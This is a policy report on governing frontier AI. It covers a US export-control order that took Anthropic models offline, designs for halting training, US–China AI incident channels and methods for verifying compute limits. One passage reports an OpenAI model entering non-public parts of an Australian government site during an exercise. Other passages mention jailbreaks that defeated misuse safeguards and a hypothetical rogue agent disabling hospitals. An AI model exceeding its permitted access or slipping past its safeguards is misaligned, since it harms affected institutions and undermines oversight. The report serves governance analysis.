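On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter under export-control law ordering it to restrict its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before making the models available to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser report in the online publication Lawfare that the department cited a possible "jailbreak" that would bypass the models' safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model itself.

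The export lawyer Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that Anthropic complied within hours. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "appropriate safeguards" were in place and let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

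One department identified the danger, issued the order and decided when to relax it. It did not need a vote, a committee's advice or another country's agreement, although the effects were worldwide. The case shows that a government can quickly take a frontier model offline when a company in its jurisdiction runs the model on servers the company controls. The case is less informative about halting training, because the order concerned access to finished models.

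### False alarms and abuse of power

The June order may have been a false alarm. According to The Standing (2026), an anonymous online tracker of government actions, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, and The Standing reports that the letter gave no details of the jailbreak.

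Loveless presents the best case for acting anyway. If officials believe a model could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. That makes sense when a wrongful halt would interrupt service for a few days and a missed danger could do lasting harm, but less so if there is no deadline for settling the dispute. Loveless's argument therefore supports a short initial halt, followed by a decision based on published reasons or at least on evidence that an independent reviewer has seen. The 30-day limit in the draft superintelligence agreement would partly meet this need, but it applies to the director-general's changes to the rules, not to a pause order against a particular training run.

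Critics also worried about the order's legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the United States had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law on when to use it or what standard to apply, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model.

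As an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains, export law can treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. A chatbot's answer clearly reaches its user, but the order restricted the models, not particular answers. It may therefore have targeted answers that did not yet exist, and the Commerce Department's own export-control bureau had previously said that potential access is not release. The essay adds that the department could, in principle, have put the models on its list of controlled items instead.

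The government and Anthropic were already in dispute over other matters, so without a public standard it was hard to tell a security measure from pressure on the company. An international body would not necessarily solve this problem. In the draft superintelligence agreement, "worrisome" behaviour is enough for a pause, but the draft does not define "worrisome". Compute limits leave less room for bias because everyone can check the same number, although they would also stop large training runs that are harmless.

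### Speed

The WHO took 30 days to declare an emergency over Covid-19, and the Security Council took almost six months to order Iran to stop enrichment. The US order took effect within hours. Most of the difference comes from how many people had to agree and how much they had to find out first. Scher and colleagues try to combine an international mandate with national speed by letting one official change the limits immediately and seek approval afterwards. They also require a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council approving an inspection.

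A fast national order has a different weakness, since competitors abroad can carry on. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Continued work abroad matters little if the aim is to fix a fault in one deployed model, but a great deal if the aim is to stop a type of training that would be dangerous anywhere. A joint halt would also need channels for governments to warn each other and some proof that the others have stopped.

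### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable and Mythos because users accessed them through the company. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it. An order to the developer would stop further official downloads but would not affect existing copies.

Scher and colleagues accept this limit. They counted between 50 and 100 existing models above their training threshold in mid-2025, many with open weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models and would restrict only large amounts of further training. This is one reason they want to halt development before a dangerous model exists. They write that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures.

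Model locking could keep future weights from running on unauthorised chips, but only if developers trained them on chips with the lock built in. It wouldn't affect models already in circulation. A halt on an open-weight model is therefore effective only before publication. After that, governments can ask hosting sites and cloud companies to remove copies, warn the public and strengthen defences, but they can't be confident that the model is gone.

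### How a halt ends

Temporary powers usually have an expiry date, like the WHO's, which last three months. The longer a halt lasts, the more the parties will want to know in advance what would end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) considers how a halt would end, assuming an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing used for training. Ending the halt would mean raising the cap in steps.

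Earlier treaties provide little help. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified what had to be achieved for the agreement to end entirely. They mainly set time limits or explained how a dissatisfied country could leave.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a cap. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not show whether the danger has passed, and companies could prepare for a burst of development as the date approached. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but it would not prove that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could deliberately cause an accident. Finke gives progress in safety research and in society's preparedness the highest rating for accuracy, but such progress is hard to define. In one public test of safeguards that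 Finke cites, several people found methods within five days that produced harmful output in all ten test cases. Even requiring a model to withstand determined attackers could keep a halt in place for a long time.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone had taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period is meant to let members respond before an outsider overtakes them.

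Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder. Their agreement has no end date, and a country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agree on which methods work, and once strong controls on misuse are in place.

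The two designs also differ in what happens if governments cannot agree. Under Finke's plan, the cap eventually expires, so a country that wants to resume the race can refuse every proposed condition and wait. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, the restrictions stay in force, so either the United States or China could refuse to relax them even after the original danger had passed.

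## How would governments communicate during an AI crisis?

For now, governments would mostly have to improvise. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, but by early December they had not said publicly who would staff it or which events would trigger a warning. Other governments would have to rely on embassies, general-purpose hotlines and personal contacts between officials.

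Suppose that an AI agent running on rented servers in one country starts disabling hospital computers in another. A crisis channel between the two governments would have four jobs:

- identification: establishing that an AI system is causing the failures, and which one
- intent: telling the other side whether the government ordered an attack, or whether criminals or a malfunction are to blame
- containment: passing on enough technical detail for the other side to block the system
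- authority: reaching someone who can act, for instance by ordering the server company to shut the agent down

Intent is the hardest thing to communicate, because a guilty government would deny involvement in the same words as an innocent one. The government receiving the denial needs some other reason to believe it, such as evidence it can check or a long record of honest messages about smaller matters. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. In either case, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

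### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Soviet leaders at first received incomplete information from the plant, and they did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away, detected contamination on a worker's shoes. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor, then used wind data to trace the contamination to the Soviet Union. Moscow admitted the accident that evening, more than 67 hours after the explosion.

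Governments needed only five months to respond with a treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another state. The country where the accident happened must then:

1. notify "forthwith" the states that are or may be physically affected, as well as the IAEA, giving the nature, time and place of the accident
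2. promptly supply details that help others protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and its own radiation measurements
3. update this information and answer questions from affected states

The IAEA passes the warning on to other governments. Each party also names a contact point that is available around the clock.

The convention's duty to report does not cover accidents whose effects stay within one country, or accidents with nuclear weapons. States "may" report weapons accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to do so voluntarily. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no radiation level above which a state must report. It depends heavily on the honesty of the state concerned. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia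 denied that an accident had happened there, and no government has accepted responsibility for the release.

The convention, one of the "underexplored" precedents in LawAI's review, would need some changes for AI. Other countries can detect a nuclear accident from its radiation, as happened at Forsmark, and governments can use the wind direction to work out which countries to warn. A misbehaving AI system might look from abroad like an ordinary computer failure, and it could affect any country with an internet connection. Other governments would therefore depend even more on a warning from the country where the system was running, and that country would find it harder to know whom to warn.

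### Hotlines and rules at sea

Notification treaties deal with accidents, while hotlines are for rivals who might mistake an accident or a defensive move for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries installed a direct teleprinter link the next year. President Johnson used it in June 1967, after Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the USS Liberty, an American ship in the Mediterranean. He told Moscow that the US aircraft taking off were only going to investigate.

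The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 added rules of behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and several had collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and to announce dangerous exercises several days ahead. They reported incidents through their naval attachés and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the size or armament of either fleet, which made it much easier to negotiate than an arms treaty. The officers who would have to explain a collision also already knew each other from the annual meetings.

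In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange messages day and night. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that people often suggest the centers as a model for a channel for communicating about AI between adversaries.

China and the United States have had their own lines since 1998, with a worse record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, recounts that American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China also left the Defense Telephone Link, a separate military line, unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan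 in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even in calmer times, a call on that line requires 48 hours' notice, which would make it useless in a crisis where leaders have minutes to respond.

### The agreement of September 2026

At trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue. China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

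It had accepted by the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington five days later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. The White House also treated the dialogue as already established, and its statement puts the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text has "in November".

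Each government described the channel in one sentence, without defining an incident, naming an office or promising to report anything. China's list ends with a separate item, in which the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither that item nor the one on AI specifies which line an officer should use if a military AI system malfunctions.

Little more was public two months later. On 10 November, Bessent again described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on the channel's staff, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. On 18 November, Al-Sayed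 still wrote that Trump and Xi "may discuss" establishing the channel at that week's summit in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI after the summit but gave no details. Officials may have arranged more in private, but in early December the public record still showed only a promise to set up the channel.

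### Two designs

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have published two proposals for filling in the details. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue adapted from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Elmgren and Koh propose a narrower notification channel run by civilian agencies.

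| | Dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | Civilian channel (Elmgren and Koh) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Agree on definitions; share information routinely; set notification procedures; review incidents afterwards | Send urgent warnings and technical facts; hold routine exchanges to keep the line in use |
| Participants | A coordinating group, with military and non-military subgroups that include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity representatives | For example, the US State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator |
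| Military matters | Included; existing defence lines would also adapt to military AI in the physical world | Clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state go to other mechanisms |

Elmgren co-wrote both proposals, and they are compatible. The channel could be part of the dialogue, since the dialogue's functions include setting notification procedures. The main choice is how closely to involve the armed forces.

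Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military contacts may be especially vulnerable when relations worsen. The record only partly supports this. The hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 was a civilian line between the two capitals. After Pelosi's visit, China cancelled three military dialogues, but it also suspended talks on climate, drugs and crime. One of the cancelled dialogues, the maritime one that Godek and Elmgren take as their model, did not resume until 2024. Civilian hosts might help somewhat, but a government that wants to show its anger can cut off either kind of contact.

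Excluding hostile acts makes sense in one respect, because no government would use the channel to report its own attack, and arguments over blame could halt practical cooperation. But in the first hour of an incident, often nobody knows who is responsible. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to deal only with technical facts, not attribution. In the hospital example, the most valuable message the host government could send would be "we did not order this", which is a statement about attribution. A civilian agency may also not know what its own country's cyber forces are doing.

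The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington could serve as a model for an AI crisis centre. Elmgren and Koh point out that its director comes from the State Department and its deputy is a serving military officer. For an AI centre, they suggest giving the deputy's post to someone from CAISI, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers. Adding an officer as well would keep the centre civilian while letting it quickly ask whether the armed forces were involved. The centre could also treat every incident as unattributed until there was evidence, so that officials could contact each other before deciding who was to blame.

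### Why two countries, and what the others lose

No international AI agency existed to host a channel, but a hotline needs only two offices, a secure connection and people who answer. Elmgren and Koh also defend the bilateral form because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and a small membership keeps out competing agendas. Going through the trade talks probably helped too, because Bessent and He were already meeting. A classification of organisations can easily miss an arrangement like this.

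Other countries benefit if the United States and China avoid a war by misunderstanding, but they have no right to a warning themselves. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The US–China channel would not have helped Australia, even if it had been running and the incident had been far worse. A treaty like the one on nuclear accidents would have required the United States to warn an affected country directly.

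Other countries also have no part in deciding what counts as an incident. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on China and the United States to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). If such rules started from the channel's definitions, other countries would inherit them. Elmgren and Koh want the design to allow for wider participation later. An easier first step would be for each side to promise to forward warnings to any country that the incident might affect, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents.

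### Does the channel need a definition?

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. Bessent's test was whether an incident amounted to a national security event, which on a plain reading would classify some incidents differently.

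| Event | National security event? | Incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A malfunctioning agent disables hospitals abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals steal the weights of a frontier model | Probably | Unclear; they name it as a reason to call, but the harm may come much later |
| A developer discovers a dangerous ability in a private test | Possibly | No, since nobody is yet in danger |
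| A model enters a government statistics site and does no damage | Perhaps, depending on the site | No |

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that governments lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. That is a good reason to agree on criteria, but not to delay setting up the channel. Johnson did not need a definition of an incident to explain the aircraft near the Liberty. A government that urgently wants to prevent a misunderstanding will call even without agreed criteria, provided that someone is there to answer.

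Definitions of a reportable incident matter more when no report arrives. Without an agreed threshold, a government that hears nothing cannot tell whether nothing has happened, the other side thought the event too minor to mention, or the other side is hiding something. It also cannot complain afterwards that the other side broke a duty to report. The WHO's rules show how to set a threshold without a precise definition. Governments must report an outbreak if at least two of these criteria are met: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Officials could apply similar criteria to an AI system, such as whether its operator has lost control of it and whether it can reach computers in other countries.

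Any threshold depends on what governments learn from their own companies. Elmgren and Koh consider domestic incident reporting underdeveloped in both the United States and China, and accept that this could cause confusion. They would open the channel anyway, because building it will take time. Until reporting improves, officials in Washington or Beijing may know less about an incident than the engineers at the company that caused it, just as officials in Moscow knew less than the plant's staff in the first hours after Chernobyl.

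## How could limits on compute and training be verified?

If two rivals agreed to limit AI training, each would want evidence that it could check for itself, which a hotline can't provide because it carries only what the other government chooses to say. At the end of 2026, inspectors could count the AI chips in any data centre that let them in, and satellites could find most very large sites that weren't hidden. But no government could yet prove to a distrustful rival what its chips had been computing. Researchers were still designing and piloting the equipment for that.

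All three of the 2023 typologies name monitoring or verification as a function. The name settles little, because an agency needs four things before it can monitor anything:

- an object to count, such as chips or operations
- a baseline declaration to compare the count with
- a way to find what nobody declared
- a standard of proof, meaning how large a violation the agency must detect, how soon and with what probability

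The IAEA has all four for nuclear material. It counts kilograms of uranium and plutonium. Governments declare their stocks, and inspectors check that each plant's opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock, comes to roughly zero. They also use satellite images and environmental samples to look for undeclared activity. For freshly reprocessed plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, about enough for a bomb, within a month.

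*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to AI. Inspectors would have to establish that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there were no hidden data centres. A cheat needs only one gap, so the weakest check largely determines how good the whole system is.

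The nuclear comparison has limits. AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because counting them shows what someone could do but not what they did. Enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can sample years later, but a finished computation may leave only a file, which its owner can copy or delete. Also, 8 kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, while the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

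### Counting operations

Baker and colleagues chose to count computing power because other inputs are harder to account for. Datasets and algorithms fit on storage devices that are easy to hide, and electricity, water and skilled engineers have many other uses. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised, and they are harder to hide because thousands of them fill a building.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic sum for a cloud company's customers, taken from earlier work by Heim and colleagues:

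operations = peak rate of one chip × share of that rate achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

Suppose a treaty requires approval for training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training achieves 40% of that, each chip delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and the run takes 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so a developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

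The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 8-bit arithmetic, the H100's peak rate roughly doubles, and about 14,500 chips would be enough. A treaty would therefore have to specify which operations count, and it would also have to set a reporting interval. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's use to the US export-control bureau or accredited auditors twice a year. That schedule may suit export controls, but a 100-day training run could start and finish between two reports.

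### Finding the chips

A chip registry is the simplest baseline. Owners declare how many chips they have and where, and update the entry when they sell or move any. Inspectors then check a random sample, and cameras can monitor the racks between visits. The START I treaty on nuclear missiles went further at some sites, where foreign inspectors stayed around the clock and searched every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Guards at a data centre would have a harder job because chips are small enough to carry out in a bag.

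New chips are easier to register than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

Chips already in use are the bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the 4.5 million untraced chips to roughly a million. If all of those were as fast as an H100 and one owner could run them together, they would complete the 10<sup>26</sup> run in three days. They are probably scattered among many owners, so this is an upper limit on the danger.

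Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the sample included only four of those.

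The table applies these findings to runs of different sizes, assuming the same chips and 100 days of training.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed | Power | Prospects of finding a secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | 0.3 MW | Very poor from outside |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 3 MW | Poor |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 29 MW | Good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 290,000 | 290 MW | Good, and concealment would be difficult |

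Proposed bans set limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in the draft superintelligence agreement, to 10<sup>27</sup>, in plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. A stricter limit stops more dangerous work but is much harder to enforce against hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known facilities than on finding unknown ones, which they consider the weakest part of verification.

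A determined government could also hide a large site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests it might build underground, pump the waste heat into a lake or put the data centre inside a power station. Electricity records would help only a little, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public sources suggest.

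### Classifying and accounting for the work

Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out how they are being used. A complete halt is the easiest to verify, since the owner can cut the power and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. Most agreements would let some work continue, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work without taking the developer's models or data.

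One approach is to detect training from the outside, since training and answering users' questions produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that this would work against a government trying to disguise training. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange huge updates to the model, but a system that answers questions mainly sends and receives text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but limit how fast they exchange data with the rest of the building. The group could still serve users, but it would be of little use in a large training run.

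Another approach is compute accounting. Inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active, subtract the hours the declared work should have taken, and ask about the remainder. The expected hours are hard to estimate because, as Baker and colleagues note, the share of a chip's peak rate that developers achieve can vary from less than 1% to around 90%.

The owner of the 29,000-chip cluster might declare a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 100 days, which implies 40% of the peak rate. If the engineers secretly reach 50%, they would finish in 80 days and could use the other 20 for an undeclared run of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors can guard against this by assuming that all developers use their chips very efficiently, but then honest developers with slower software will have unexplained chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest offering these developers technical help.

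Power meters alone add little to a check of the figures. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work could be consistent with the readings. In the worst case it was more than the machine's entire declared capacity, so the readings ruled out nothing useful. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed, the figure fell to about 6% in the most favourable case. If that held for the cluster in the example, 6% would still be 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, six times the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement.

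### Re-running part of the training log

Inspectors can check a declared training run without repeating all of it. The method, which Baker and colleagues call partial re-execution, builds on work by Jia and colleagues in 2021 and Shavit in 2023:

1. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training, along with the data and code used between copies.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, so that nobody can change the files later without the inspectors noticing.
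3. The inspectors choose some segments of the log at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved copy at the beginning of each segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.

Suppose that 5% of the segments are false. The chance that 59 randomly chosen segments are all genuine is then 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or a little under 5%, so re-running them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The number of segments needed hardly depends on the length of the log. If the run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has 10,000 segments, the inspectors repeat only 0.6% of it, which would take 1,000 chips about 17 days.

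Five percent of this run is 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the treaty's limit is 10<sup>24</sup>, that is five times the limit, and inspectors have to be able to detect false entries that make up only 1% of the log. To have the same 95% chance of detecting them, inspectors would need to re-run 299 segments. The equipment and time the agency needs therefore depend on the standard of proof, which a typology that lists "monitoring" does not specify.

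The calculation also assumes that every false segment fails the test, which a cheat would try to prevent. A cheat could join genuine pieces of different training runs, so that only the joins are false. With one false join among 10,000 segments, a sample of 59 would find it less than 1% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment. A cheat could also write "training" code that copies in a finished model. Inspectors can make forgery harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the data, but researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

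Honest developers may also fail the test, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations. Two runs of the same program can therefore give different results. Inspectors have to allow for this without leaving room for fraud. Developers can avoid the problem for trained models by using whole-number arithmetic.

Both sides also have to trust the computer that does the re-running. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side supply its own chips and the two sides compare results under controls that protect the developer's secrets. Even then, re-running a log shows only that the logged work took place. Inspectors still need accounting to find unlogged work and a registry to find undeclared chips.

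### Chips that report on themselves

Security features inside the chip could automate much of this verification. A chip might run only approved basic software, sign a record of each job and prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers in known locations. This would give inspectors the most detailed view of the work. But the government being checked would have the chip in its possession, and might have excellent engineers. If they extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its messages, they could make another device impersonate it.

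Such features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers can fix some faults with new software, but others are permanent. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both sides can examine them and technicians can add them to existing data centres. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all of a cluster's traffic as raw evidence. Taps that read every exchange between individual chips may require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to them. Scher and Thiergart discuss a more ambitious device, a secure processor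 that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and can destroy the chip if someone opens the case.

### Staff who might talk

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues want employees to visit an inspector-controlled office at regular intervals and for equal lengths of time, so that their employer cannot tell who reported something. During the visit, employees could read the declarations about their own work and say whether they are true.

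Human sources have exposed secret weapons programmes. An Iranian opposition group revealed hidden nuclear sites in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the first senior scientist did not defect until 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect. That treaty had no inspections or regular interviews, which might have exposed the programme sooner. Nobody knows how much sooner interviews would expose a forbidden AI training run, which might last only a few months. A government could also choose a small, loyal team, which could do more as AI takes over more of the engineering.

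### What was ready by the end of 2026?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole task. Three rely on technology: features inside chips, network taps, and sensors combined with the re-running of computations. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues expect the human layers to be usable with little preparation, though with uncertain results. They think a capable state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

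| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspections of declared sites | Possible at once, if governments grant access |
| Chip registry | Less than a year to set up, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Satellite search for large sites | In use by researchers |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Established in other fields; little preparation needed |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install, according to Scher and Thiergart |
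| Secure location reports from chips | At least two years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Re-running logs and compute accounting | Research and early pilots |
| Several governments jointly approving each run by cryptographic signature | No prototype |

The technology advanced less than might be expected in the two years after Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed compute accounting as needing research and development. Limited funding is one likely reason. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for work on secure add-on devices, about the price of 140 H100s, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says rules for data centres could be verified "within a few years", but only with a serious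 effort.

The pilots are small. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for re-running work. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents working software that produces signed records of training jobs and lets an outsider check whether anyone has altered the files. It handles classification and regression on tables and images, far from the scale of a frontier model. The technology would have to pass a test in which a hostile government tries to cheat on a cluster of thousands of chips, and neither project amounts to such a test.

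### Would a compute limit keep working?

Better algorithms are the main threat to a compute limit because they reduce the compute needed to train a given model. Scher and colleagues cite a yearly fall of two-thirds. If that continues, a model that now takes 29,000 chips 100 days to train would need about 9,600 chips after one year, 3,200 after two and 1,100 after three. A secret site with 1,100 chips would look like any other commercial building.

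The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on broad tests with less computing than before. This would keep the rule up to date but extend it towards the small sites that are hardest to find. The research ban in the draft superintelligence agreement is meant to slow the decline in computing needed, but it would depend mainly on interviews and whistleblowers, because new ideas leave very little for inspectors to count. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than a permanent ban and fits the evidence better.

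Developers can also spread training across several sites. Six sites with 5,000 chips each would be enough for the run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each would draw only about 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to identify reliably. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips instead of buildings. A chip stays in the registry wherever its owner moves it, and limits on outside connections would make it harder to train across sites. New training methods that exchange less data make those limits less effective, and the registry may not cover consumer graphics cards. The registry would be most useful if it started early, while few untracked chips were in circulation.

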